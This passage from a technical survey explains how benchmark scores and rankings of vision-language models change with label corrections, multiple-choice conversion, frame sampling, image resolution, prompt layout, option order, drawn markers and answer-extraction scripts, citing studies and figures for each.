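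Label errors can reverse a ranking. Kisel and colleagues tested models on 159 photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert had relabelled. With the official labels and the full list, GPT-4o scored 64.2% and EVA-02 scored 73.6%. With the expert's labels, GPT-4o scored 84.3% and EVA-02 scored 80.5%. GPT-4o's 3.8-point lead is within the noise for so few photographs, but its earlier 9.4-point deficit is gone.

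Easy multiple-choice questions hide labelling errors. In 88 of the 625 sampled photographs, the official label was wrong or no ImageNet class was present. GPT-4o still picked the official label nearly every time when the other options were random, because they fitted worse. Its 99.6% score therefore includes dozens of answers marked correct that name something not in the picture.

The shifted test sets also contain wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues estimate at least 433 among the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A and 2,861 among the 50,889 images in ImageNet Sketch. They infer this from images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agree with each other but not with the label, and assume that the two models are as reliable on these test sets as on ImageNet.

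### Adding and removing options in other benchmarks

Turning open questions into multiple choice keeps a model from losing marks over wording, such as replying "a brown dog" when the reference answer is "dog". *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that the official string-matching script gave GPT-4o 32% on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. When people corrected the script's mistakes, the score rose to 88%.

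Converting a benchmark to multiple choice requires writing wrong options. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of producing them for MMMU questions, measuring the average accuracy of four small models. Accuracy was 41.8% with the original human-written options and 46.0% with those from a simple automatic method. It was 40.7% with their own system, in which several copies of GPT-4o propose, criticise and revise options. When they removed the step that repairs faulty questions, accuracy fell to 37.8%, but the questions were more likely to have a second defensible answer, so a model could lose marks for a reasonable choice. A low score on a converted benchmark can therefore come from hard questions or faulty ones, and the questions have to be checked to tell which.

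Adding options has a more predictable effect. GPT-4o's score fell 10.7 points when MMMU-Pro increased the options from four to ten. The guessing formula gives $k \approx 0.53$ for its four-option score of 64.7% and predicts 57.6% with ten options, so fewer lucky guesses account for about 7 of the 10.7 points.

The reverse conversion turns multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones by removing the options. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) used a language model to rewrite each correct option as a free-text reference answer. The model was told to add no information and to remove any trace of the options. This works when the question makes sense by itself. A question such as "Which of these is closest to the door?" loses part of its content, because the options name the objects to compare.

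### Changing what the model receives

Some conversions keep the question and answer but change how the question is presented. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,500 questions twice, once as typed text and once as an image of the same text. Any picture that came with a question was included both times. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 81.9% to 80.3%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 69.5% to 57.8%. MiMo-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 61.9% and 61.6%. GPT-5.2 therefore led MiMo-VL by 7.6 points on typed questions but trailed it by 3.8 points when the questions were images.

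Legibility explains part of the loss. In an early test, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL correctly answered 76.0% of a set of text-only questions when they were typed, 68.5% when they were shown as images in Arial, and 64.5% when they were shown as images in a handwriting font. On the final benchmark, Liu and colleagues used separate software to extract the text from the images, then gave that text to the same model. Its score rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, compared with 59.1% on the original typed questions.

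Image resolution can reorder models in the same way. For *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) shrank the images in 1,200 questions, all with sides longer than 1,344 pixels, to 12 sizes. With the longer side at 112 pixels, GPT-4o scored 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 36.2%. At 1,344 pixels, Qwen2.5-VL led by 59.9% to 56.7%. Small reductions often do no harm. On the optimisation problems of *MM-OptBench* (2026), three models averaged 16.1% at full size, 16.8% with width and height at 80%, and 2.4% at 20%. An unreported resizing step may therefore be harmless on one benchmark and change the results on another, depending on how small the important details are.

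Most models can't process every frame of a video, so the evaluator has to choose some. In *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter*, Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues (2025) reran small models on MVBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about short clips. The models' published scores were based on different frame choices. InternVL3 received 16 evenly spaced frames, Qwen2.5-VL received two per second up to 768, and Ovis2 received at most 12. The researchers first gave every model two frames per second, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 96. They then used an algorithm called MaxInfo to choose up to 96 frames that differed most from one another.

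| Model | Published score | Same evenly spaced frames | Frames chosen by MaxInfo |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 70.0% | 65.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 67.0% | 64.3% | 68.4% |
| Ovis2 | 64.9% | 65.8% | 62.8% |

A different model scores highest in each column. The standard error is about 0.8 points, so the three models are roughly level in the middle column, while Qwen2.5-VL's lead in the last one is clear. Giving every model the same frames removes one source of confusion, but those frames may not suit the task. On *MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025), which tests spatial understanding, models did much better with frames spread over the whole video than with consecutive frames from one part of it, and models given a single frame sometimes scored near chance. Published tables still compare models that were given different numbers of frames. One in *Q-Frame* (2025), a paper on choosing frames, includes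 a model that used 96 frames and another that used 128 on one benchmark and 256 on the next.

### Testing on a subset

Evaluators often run part of a benchmark to save money. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, studied questions made by drawing markers on pictures from older depth and image-matching datasets, for example to ask which of two marked points is closer to the camera. BLINK, a well-known example, has only about 100 questions per task. Feng and colleagues built a much larger pool, drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from it, and found that the ranking of nine models changed substantially between sets. Such changes are expected, because a model that scores 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

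Larger samples fix that problem but don't remove the effect of the markers. Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on the depth questions when the markers were red, but lost to it when they were blue. Changing the marker style shifted a model's accuracy on the same questions by as much as 21 points.

A carefully chosen subset of questions can preserve the ranking of models much better than a random one. Kang and Lee (2026) started from 43 benchmarks and the results of 30 models, and report in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* that they could drop over 97% of the questions while preserving the ranking. They favoured questions on which the models differed most. The variance of the models' results on a question is $\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the share of models that answer it correctly. This is 0.25 when half of them succeed, 0.09 when 90% do, and zero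 when all do. They also favoured questions whose embedding changed most when the image was added, and kept a variety of questions within each benchmark.

This selection preserves the models' ranking but lowers all their average scores, because it removes questions that every model answers correctly. A model's score on the reduced set is therefore comparable only with other scores on that set. The selection of questions also depends on which models took part, although Ok and colleagues tested it on models they had held out.

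### Surgical questions

Medical benchmarks combine several of these conversions. *Protocol-Controlled Zero-Shot Benchmarking of Vision–Language Models for Surgical VQA* (Almahri, 2026) is a master's thesis motivated by the wide variation in published accuracies for questions about surgical images. It tests models of different sizes on two datasets, one from robotic and keyhole surgery and one from endoscopy of the digestive tract. The models give open-ended answers, answer with added context in the prompt, or choose from a list of options.

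The format substantially changed the ranking of the models, and multiple choice often inflated accuracy by limiting the possible answers. Adding outside medical knowledge helped with questions that depend on it. On questions about what is visible in the image, misleading text could make answers worse, and it led some models to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. So two papers can correctly report very different zero-shot scores on the same surgical dataset.

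Two other papers show how this affects comparisons with fine-tuned models. *Surgery-R1* (2025) reports accuracy below 5% for general models tested zero-shot on the surgical dataset EndoVis-18, and 65.0% for Qwen2.5-VL after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning teaches a model the dataset's expected answers as well as surgery, so the 60-point gap probably overstates how much more the fine-tuned model can recognise. *SurgCheck* (2026) uses a language model to grade zero-shot answers on a five-point scale, counting 4 or 5 as correct, but grades fine-tuned models by exact match. This is a sensible way to grade free-text answers, but it means the two sets of accuracies are not directly comparable.

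### When old scores stop being a reference point

A benchmark converted for a new kind of model often keeps its name, images and most of its labels, but its old scores may no longer apply, depending on what else has changed.

| Conversion | What stays the same | What changes | Are the old scores still a reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers or a full list, matched to all the classes | Images, labels, number of classes | The way a reply becomes a prediction | Yes, with the matching method stated |
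| A few options per image | Images and labels | Chance rate and difficulty of the alternatives | No |
| Corrected labels | Images | Which predictions count as correct | Only after rescoring old predictions |
| Questions as images, other frames or resolution | Questions and answers | What the model receives | Only after rerunning the old models |
| Random subset | Type of question and scoring | Amount of noise | Yes, within a wider margin of error |
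| Subset chosen to separate models | Scoring | Average difficulty | For rankings at most |

Corrected labels are the easiest change to handle, because an evaluator who has saved a model's predictions can score them again without rerunning the model. In the other cases, the evaluator has to test at least one older model on the converted benchmark. For multiple choice, CLIP or a supervised classifier can answer a four-option question if the evaluator compares only its scores for those four classes. The comparison is unfair if the options come from the older model's mistakes. EVA-02 would do unusually badly on questions built from the classes it confuses, which would make GPT-4o look better beside it than it should.

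## How much do the wording and layout of the prompt change scores and rankings?

Prompt details that a person taking the test would hardly notice change some generative models' scores by more than the gap between competing models, although a few unusual prompts cause most of the largest changes. For example, two evaluators may use the same images, questions, options and answer key, but one labels the options "A." to "D." and the other "(a)" to "(d)", or one puts the image before the question and the other puts it after.

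### The same questions in 48 layouts

Many models are biased towards certain positions in a list of options. A model that defaults to A scores higher on a benchmark where A is often correct. Circular evaluation removes this advantage. The evaluator asks a four-option question four times and rotates the options each time, so the right answer appears once under each letter. A model that always picks A then gets one of the four right, wherever the right answer was first placed.

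Averaging the results from the four rotations gives a model that always picks A a score of 25%. MMBench, a general benchmark that uses circular evaluation, is stricter and gives credit only if the model answers every rotation correctly. A model that always picks A then scores zero, and random guessing scores about 0.4% ($0.25^4$). Both rules require four times as many model runs as testing a single order, and they cover only 4 of the 24 possible orders.

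In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues averaged over the rotations, so a preference for one position can't explain their results. They combined four sets of labels (A, a, 1 and I), four kinds of punctuation ("A.", "A:", "A)" and "(A)") and three ways of separating the options (line breaks, commas and semicolons), which makes 48 layouts. They tested seven open models, with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters each, on five benchmarks in every layout. The prompt asked for the label alone, and a reply counted as correct only if it matched the right label exactly.

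The table shows accuracy on A-OKVQA, a set of 1,145 questions about photographs that also require general knowledge. The prompts put each answer option on its own line. The last column shows the share of replies to the "(a)" layout that were valid labels.

| Model | "A." | "(A)" | "I." | "(a)" | Valid replies with "(a)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 91.1% | 90.7% | 59.9% | 42.4% | 47.5% |
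| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.0% | 88.2% | 86.2% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 86.6% | 79.0% | 85.0% | 44.3% | 54.0% |
| Phi-4 | 82.6% | 82.9% | 78.2% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Phi-3.5 | 81.0% | 81.1% | 80.1% | 78.7% | 96.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.1% | 78.9% | 77.6% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 78.6% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 78.1% | 100% |

LLaVA-OneVision ranks first when the answer options are labeled "A." and second to last when they are labeled "(a)", the standard layout for A-OKVQA. Its scores with the two layouts differ by nearly 50 points. With Roman numerals, it ranks last.

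Most of the 48 layouts lower scores much less. When the answer options are labelled with capital letters and listed on separate lines, the seven models rank in the same order whether the punctuation is "A.", "A:" or "A)". With "A:", every model scores within 0.6 points of its best on A-OKVQA. Qwen2.5-VL came first in all 48 layouts on HRBench-4K, a test with very large images. The top model also stayed the same on MMBench and V\*Bench, but lower-ranked models often changed places.

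Larger models are less sensitive to prompt layout in some model families but not in others. On V\*Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored between 72.7% and 81.7%, depending on the layout, and the 32-billion version scored between 78.9% and 81.5%. The smaller model scored higher than the larger one in 7 of the 48 layouts. In the Gemma 3 family, the larger version had the wider range of scores.

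Rosenthal and colleagues also tested two models from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 family. Across prompt layouts, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8%, and GPT-5.2-nano between 57.2% and 61.4%. Each range is 4.2 points, or about 25 answers out of the 596 prompts in V\*Bench after rotation, so some of the variation is probably noise. GPT-5.2-mini beat GPT-5.2-nano in every layout.

### Why a bracket can matter

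A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Some vocabularies contain "(A" as a single token, so the tokenizer splits "(A)" into "(A" and ")". The separate token "A", which the model has to reply with, then never appears beside its option.

Rosenthal and colleagues compared layouts in which the tokenizer merged the label with neighboring characters with those in which the label stayed separate. When the label was merged, accuracy was lower by 43.4 points for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 for LLaVA-OneVision, 18.3 for Qwen2-VL and 5.0 for Phi-3.5, but slightly higher for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL. Gemma 3's tokenizer kept the label separate in every layout, and its accuracy varied the least of the seven models.

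The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the fused token and the bare label. It was between 0.01 and 0.27 for the four models that lost accuracy. For Phi-4 it was 0.61, which may be why Phi-4 could still treat the fused token as a label. But Qwen2.5-VL lost no accuracy with a similarity of only 0.24, so a model can evidently learn to handle the fused token in some other way.

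The problem could affect MMMU and MMMU-Pro, which print their options as "(A)". On A-OKVQA, only Qwen2-VL scored much lower with that layout and line breaks, so the effect on the MMMU benchmarks is probably smaller than the drops in the "(a)" column.

Some labels work better than others even when the tokenizer keeps them separate. In an analysis on V\*Bench, accuracy averaged 80.1% with lowercase letters and 74.3% with Roman numerals. In attention heads that copy a label from the prompt into the answer, the researchers measured the gap in attention between the top label and the runner-up. The gap was 0.65 for lowercase letters and 0.50 for Roman numerals, and it correlated with accuracy at 0.93 over five sets of labels. Five points are few for a correlation, but it was equally strong on A-OKVQA. Familiarity with the labels can't be the whole explanation, since the names of Greek letters,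 which tests rarely use, did better than numbers.

### Rewording the request

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) varied the instructions far more widely. They wrote 61 prompts in 15 categories and gave them to ten models on MMStar, MMMU-Pro and the video benchmark MVBench. The baseline prompt added "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." after the options. Other prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, used JSON, contained spelling mistakes, offered a $100 tip or threatened a penalty for errors.

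Changing the prompt moved scores by up to 15%, and the direction depended on the kind of model. Eight open models did best with short, plain instructions, and most of them lost accuracy when the prompt used JSON or asked for reasoning. The two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored higher when they were allowed to reason and lower when they had to reply with only a letter. Their scores also varied more across prompts, with a standard deviation above the all-model median of 0.78 points in every category. Most open models exceeded that median in only six of the 15 categories.

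Users would want some of this sensitivity. One prompt telling the model to act as a careless student who misreads questions cut the proprietary models' accuracy by about half. A model that ignored this instruction would look more robust but be worse at following instructions.

*PARC*, a framework by Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), separates changes of wording from changes of meaning. The researchers altered the questions or images of seven datasets in 11 ways and tested 22 models from 2023 and 2024. Reversing a question's meaning can change the chance of guessing right, so they rescaled every score $s$ by the score $s_{\text{rand}}$ expected from random answers. For scores above chance,

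$$s_{\text{calib}} = \frac{s - s_{\text{rand}}}{1 - s_{\text{rand}}}.$$

Suppose a picture shows a red pen, and the options are pen, notebook and cup. "Which object is red?" has one right answer among the three, and "Which object is not red?" has two. If a model scores 70% on the first kind of question and 80% on the second, rescaling for chance gives 0.55 and 0.40, so the higher raw score doesn't show that the model is better at negation.

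The table shows results for changes to the question, averaged over the models and datasets. Consistency is the share of questions on which the model kept its answer when the meaning stayed the same, or changed it when the meaning changed, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Version of the question | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal has longer fur? (original) | 0.49 | – |
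| State which animal has longer fur. | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Which fur is longer? | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur? | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Which animal has not longer fur? | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Which animal has less long fur? | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Which animal has shorter fur? | 0.24 | 0.09 |

On a question with two options, rescaled accuracies of 0.49 and 0.42 correspond to 74.5% and 71%, so the worst rewording lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. Replacing "longer" with "shorter" lowered it by more than 12. That larger drop reflects poor understanding more than prompt design, since the models often gave the same answer to opposite questions.

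Blurring, brightening or rotating the image had effects about as large as rewording the question. Reliability depended more on model family than on size. InternVL2 models were the most stable, and the 2-billion-parameter version was about as reliable as the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Schmalfuss and colleagues suspect this is because of carefully selected training data, although they could not test this directly.

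### What comes first

Generative models normally process their input in one direction, so each token can draw only on what came before it. The model therefore encodes whichever comes first, the picture or the question, without information from the other.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, tested several sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 on 12 benchmarks, with either the picture or the text first in the prompt. Putting the text first lowered every model's average score, by between 2.1 and 6.3 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the models trained mainly with the picture first. An evaluator who uses the less familiar order may therefore publish scores several points too low.

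They also tried putting the picture and question in the prompt, then repeating both. All 12 models in this test improved on average, including GPT-5.4 mini by 1.7 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.3 and Gemini 3 Flash by 1.1. The repetition adds no information about the task, yet it raised Gemini 3 Flash from 76.8% to 82.4% on MATH-Vision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. The gains were similar enough across models that their ranking by overall average barely changed, with only the two closest models ending up tied.

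*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on how order affects newer models. In May 2026, they tested 18 models by shuffling answer options, text passages, ranked documents, sets of images, and mixtures of text and images. Each model answered every item in six orders, and the flip rate is the share of items on which it gave more than one answer. For answer options, they matched each letter to its option, so a model that chose the same option under a new letter did not count as flipping.

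| Model | Answer options | Sets of images | Average of all five kinds of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 10% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 13% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-VL (27 billion parameters) | 27% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL (0.8 billion) | 79% | 35% | 62% |

These rates are high partly because one different answer in six attempts counts as a flip. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time would flip on 26% of items, since $1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$. Paruchuri and colleagues measured how much the Gemini models' answers vary when nothing changes by sending the same order six times. On a set of medical image questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 3% of items with a fixed order and 10% with shuffled images. Gemini 3 Flash flipped on 10% and 14%, so most of its apparent sensitivity to order was noise.

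Order had a moderate effect on accuracy. Across 26 combinations of model, dataset and kind of input, accuracy averaged 62.9% in a single pass, 58.0% with the worst order and 67.4% with the best. Asking Gemini 3.1 Pro to restate the evidence in a standard form before answering cut its flip rate from 30% to 18% on a medical text task, but the rate stayed at 29% on visual mathematics problems.

Shuffling can change what a question means. The researchers had to discard 52 of 70 items from one image benchmark because their questions or options referred to an image's position, as in "the second picture".

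### Marks drawn on the picture

Feng and colleagues varied the markers in questions that depend on markers drawn in the image. They started from a small red circle with its label above and made 16 variants by changing the size, shape, colour and label position.

Averaged over nine models, marker size and label position changed accuracy more than colour or shape did. Colour had a large effect on some models, though, perhaps because their training images included red markers. No style was best for every model. When models matched points between two photographs, smaller label text lowered Llama 4 Scout's score by more than 10 points and moved it from third place to sixth.

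Larger or square markers also raised the score of InternVL3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to about the level of Gemini 2.5 Pro or above it on BLINK's depth questions. That comparison is weaker evidence because BLINK's tasks are so small. To separate the effect of the markers from chance differences in the questions, Feng and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from their larger pool and compared two styles on each sample. Most styles made a significant difference for at least one of the nine models, but about 37% would do so by chance alone at the usual 5% level ($1 - 0.95^9$). The swings of 10 to 20 points are therefore more convincing than the count of significant results.

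The amount of JPEG compression also reordered models on these tasks. On MME, a conventional benchmark without drawn markers, compression made no significant difference.

### Sensitive models or rigid scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring method, not the models. They tested seven text models with 12 templates on each of six benchmarks. Traditional scoring compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options in multiple-choice questions, and uses a script to compare replies to open questions with the reference answer. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written answer matched the correct one.

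Under traditional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On MATH, where the traditional script can recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, both methods gave stable results.

To compare rankings, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of templates,

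$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $K$ is the number of models and $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s ranks under the two templates. With four models, a single swap between neighbours gives 0.8. For the four open models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last figure still means a good deal of reshuffling.

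This argument explains the most striking result in the 48-layout study. When options were labelled "(a)", LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.4%, but only 47.5% of its replies were valid labels. It was right on about 89% of those, close to its 91.1% with "A.". For Qwen2-VL, the corresponding figures are 82% and 86.6%. The models probably copied the single token "(a" from the prompt, and the script rejected it. A script that ignored brackets would likely have recovered most of the 50-point drop. Rosenthal and colleagues write that failures to follow the format play only a minor role in their results, which holds for most layouts but not for their headline example.

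Invalid replies do not explain the drop in accuracy with Roman numerals. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell by 31 points even though 99.4% of its replies were valid. A different scoring method would not correct replies that name the wrong option.

Answer extraction is also unlikely to explain several other results. Ismithdeen and colleagues checked their extraction by hand for two models, and it matched a human reading more than 99% of the time. The flips under shuffled options are changes in the content of the chosen answer, regardless of its letter. Recolouring a marker changes neither the question's text nor the answer format, so it is hard to see how a script could cause the resulting change.

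The human check by Hua and colleagues also limits their own claim. Annotators judged the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, but on GPQA the share was only 52%. For the remaining questions, about a quarter overall, whether the answer was right depended on the template. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average, but they matter to a user who asks a question only once.

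### One prompt, the best prompt or many

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt, which takes little effort and is easy for other evaluators to repeat. But a shared prompt can still favour one model over another. In *TP-Eval*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two models whether people in photographs were wearing helmets. With "Is the person in the picture wearing a helmet?", DeepSeek-VL led LLaVA-1.5 by 79% to 65%. A wordier instruction to evaluate whether the person was wearing adequate headgear put LLaVA ahead by 88% to 61%. Turning that instruction into a question restored DeepSeek's lead, at 83% to 69%.

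They conclude that an evaluation should measure each model under its best prompt, because users also refine their prompts until they get good results. Their procedure searches for that prompt automatically:

1. GPT-4o mini proposes three new versions of the benchmark's prompt.
2. The model under test answers about 20 labelled questions with each version.
3. Each version gets the score $0.8\,a + 0.2\,s$, where $a$ is accuracy and $s$ is similarity to the original prompt. GPT-4o mini also explains the wrong answers.
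4. GPT-4o mini uses the scores and explanations to propose better versions.
5. After 16 rounds, the procedure picks the prompt with the highest score, now with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

On 83 tasks, this raised LLaVA-1.5 from 50.4 to 54.4, DeepSeek-VL from 55.2 to 57.3 and a small InternVL model from 54.6 to 56.9. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between first and last shrank from 4.8 points to 2.9.

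The main difficulty is that the prompt is chosen using only 20 labelled questions. The standard error of an 80% score on that many questions is about 9 points, so the best of some 48 prompts wins partly by luck. LLaVA got worse by about 6% on six tasks, which Xie and colleagues attribute to overfitting. When they left out the explanations of wrong answers, one winning prompt included the rule that option A meant normal behaviour and option B abnormal, a pattern in the examples that had nothing to do with the task. The result is a zero-shot score with a tuned prompt, which suits users who have labelled examples and are willing to search for a prompt, as few do for an ordinary question.

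They also tried a version without labels from the target task, in which GPT-4o mini received prompts that had worked for the same model on other tasks. This version raised LLaVA's helmet score from 65% to 86%, while the version with labels reached 92%. They tested only three tasks, but someone facing a new task could follow this procedure.

Results from text models suggest that asking for step-by-step reasoning gives most of the accuracy gain that comes from searching for a better prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks. Average accuracy was 60.5% with the standard prompt, 66.2% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 66.3% with methods that searched for better instructions and examples. Using each model's best prompt instead of the standard one changed the ranking on five of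 the seven benchmarks, though some of the changes were small. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard knowledge questions, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with the standard prompt and trailed by 2.2 with each model's best prompt, but each score had a margin of error of about 3 points.

Evaluators may not need to search for the best layout for each model. Rosenthal and colleagues described the options to the seven models and asked each which layout it preferred. Six chose capital letters on separate lines, and their choices ranked between 5th and 15th of the 48 on average. Phi-4 chose numbers separated by commas, which ranked 34th. A shared prompt with "A:" and line breaks would have been close to the best for nearly every model. How much room the prompt should leave for reasoning remains contentious, because more room helped the proprietary models in *Promptception* but not the open ones.

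A third approach is to test each model with many prompts and summarize the scores. Ismithdeen and colleagues use a trimmed mean, which drops the six highest and six lowest of a model's 61 scores and averages the remaining 49, so that one unusually good or bad prompt has little influence. The table shows the effect on MMMU-Pro with four options.

| Model | Baseline prompt | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
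| InternVL2.5 (38 billion parameters) | 59.3% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 57.8% |

With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o is 5.8 points behind InternVL2.5. On the trimmed mean, all three models are within 0.9 points of one another, less than the standard error of about 1.2 points on 1,730 questions.

The trimmed mean depends on which prompts are in the pool. The researchers class 18 of their 61 prompts as negative, meaning misleading or adversarial. Trimming removes only the six lowest-scoring and six highest-scoring prompts, so at least 12 of the 18 stay in the average unless some of them are among the six highest. A pool with fewer negative prompts would give a different average, and possibly a different ranking. The average is most useful if the pool resembles what users type, but nobody has measured whether it does for these benchmarks.

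Averaging does not require dozens of prompts. If a model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points across reasonable prompts, the score on one random prompt is typically 3 points from the model's average, and the mean score over nine prompts is about 1 point away ($3/\sqrt{9}$). Running nine layouts instead of 48 would have cut the layout study's computing time from 2,264 hours to about 425.

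## How is a written answer turned into a score?

Evaluators mark a generative model's answer right or wrong in three main ways. A script can search the text reply for an option letter or a number, a second language model can read the reply and grade it, or the evaluator can ignore the reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The choice of method can change a model's score by more than 20 points.

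### Finding the answer in the text

Scripts can have trouble extracting even a numeric answer from a reply. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used three scripts to score the same set of replies from one text model to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.4%. Taking the number after the benchmark's final-answer marker gave 87.9%. A looser script, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign near the end, gave 54.6%, partly because it sometimes picked up an intermediate step.

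A script also can't find an answer if the reply is cut off before the model gives one. Evaluators limit the length of replies. With a limit of 256 tokens, the same model scored 51.6%, because 59% of its replies hit the limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2%. In a separate run with the model's reasoning mode on, the reasoning used up all 256 tokens and accuracy was 8.4%.

In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) audited the scoring scripts released with eight benchmarks for vision-language models. They collected replies from five open models, each small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. They then scored the same replies under different rules, so any change in the score had to come from the rule.

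Small details of a scoring script can greatly change a model's score. The script for ScienceQA, a set of science questions, accepts only the exact form "The answer is B." Llama 3.2 usually put the letter in brackets, and the script replaced those answers with random ones. When Hasan and Lwowski accepted both forms and marked everything else wrong, Llama's score rose from 44.8% to 74.3%.

MMAD, a benchmark on spotting faults in industrial parts, comes with thirteen scoring scripts. Eleven take the last option letter in a reply as the answer, and two take the first. The choice makes no difference for a model that replies with one letter, but Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking restates the options in its reasoning before it answers. It scored 78.4% with the last letter and 68.9% with the first. The last letter was the right one to use because it matched the model's stated answer in all 1,666 replies that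 gave one.

### When the script finds no answer

One MMAD question asks whether a part is defective, with the options "Yes" and "No". A model replied, "The object is a nail." That doesn't answer the question, but MMAD's script marked it correct. When the script finds no option letter in a reply, it picks the option spelled most like the reply, however weak the similarity. "Yes" shares two letters with the reply in the same order (e and s), while "No" shares only one, so the script chose "Yes", which was the correct answer.

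What a script does in this situation is its fallback rule. Hasan and Lwowski found four kinds.

| Fallback rule | Result for "The object is a nail" | Benchmarks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Closest option | Correct | MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA, MathVista |
| Random option | Correct half the time | MMMU, ScienceQA |
| Fixed default ("yes") | Correct | POPE |
| Mark as wrong | Wrong | MathVision |

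MathVista only partly belongs in the first row, because a language model extracts the answer before the script matches it to the closest option.

It is easy to work out what a random fallback is worth. Suppose a share $r$ of a model's answers is readable and right, and a share $u$ is unreadable. Marking unreadable answers wrong gives a score of $r$, while choosing at random among $k$ options gives an expected score of

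$$r + \frac{u}{k}.$$

If 30% of the answers are unreadable, replacing them with random choices adds an average of 15 percentage points to the score with two options, 7.5 with four and 3 with ten. Scoring the same replies twice can also give different results. On 500 two-option questions, the number of correct guesses among the 150 random choices has a standard deviation of about 6, or 1.2 points.

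In principle, the way unreadable answers are scored can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A always answers with a letter and is right on 60% of two-option questions, while model B gives readable, correct answers to 50% and unreadable answers to 30%. A leads by 10 points if unreadable answers count as wrong, but trails by 5 on average if each one is replaced with a random choice between the two options.

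The closest-option rule raised scores more than random guessing would have. On MMAD's 1,670 questions, 29% of the replies from Pixtral, a model with 12 billion parameters, were unreadable. Pixtral scored 65.6% with the closest-option rule and 44.4% when unreadable replies counted as wrong. The difference is 21 points, and random guessing would have added about 15. Llama 3.2, with 37% unreadable, scored 74.1% and 52.2%, a difference of 22 points. Hasan and Lwowski attribute the size of the effect to the rule's tendency to pick one option that is often correct. The other three models answered with clear letters and scored the same under both rules.

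The prompt clearly told models to answer directly with the option's letter, but Pixtral once replied, "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." After the length limit was raised from 16 to 64 tokens, 27% of Pixtral's replies and 33% of Llama's were still unreadable.

The fallback mattered less on most other benchmarks, adding at most 8.7 points on MMMU, 8.3 on OmniMedVQA (medical images) and 2.5 on POPE. On MathVision, a script failed to read 54% to 69% of answers, but the fallback added nothing because it marks unread answers wrong. When Hasan and Lwowski varied only the fallback, they found no reliable change in the ranking of the five models, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the scores.

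### What the models had actually answered

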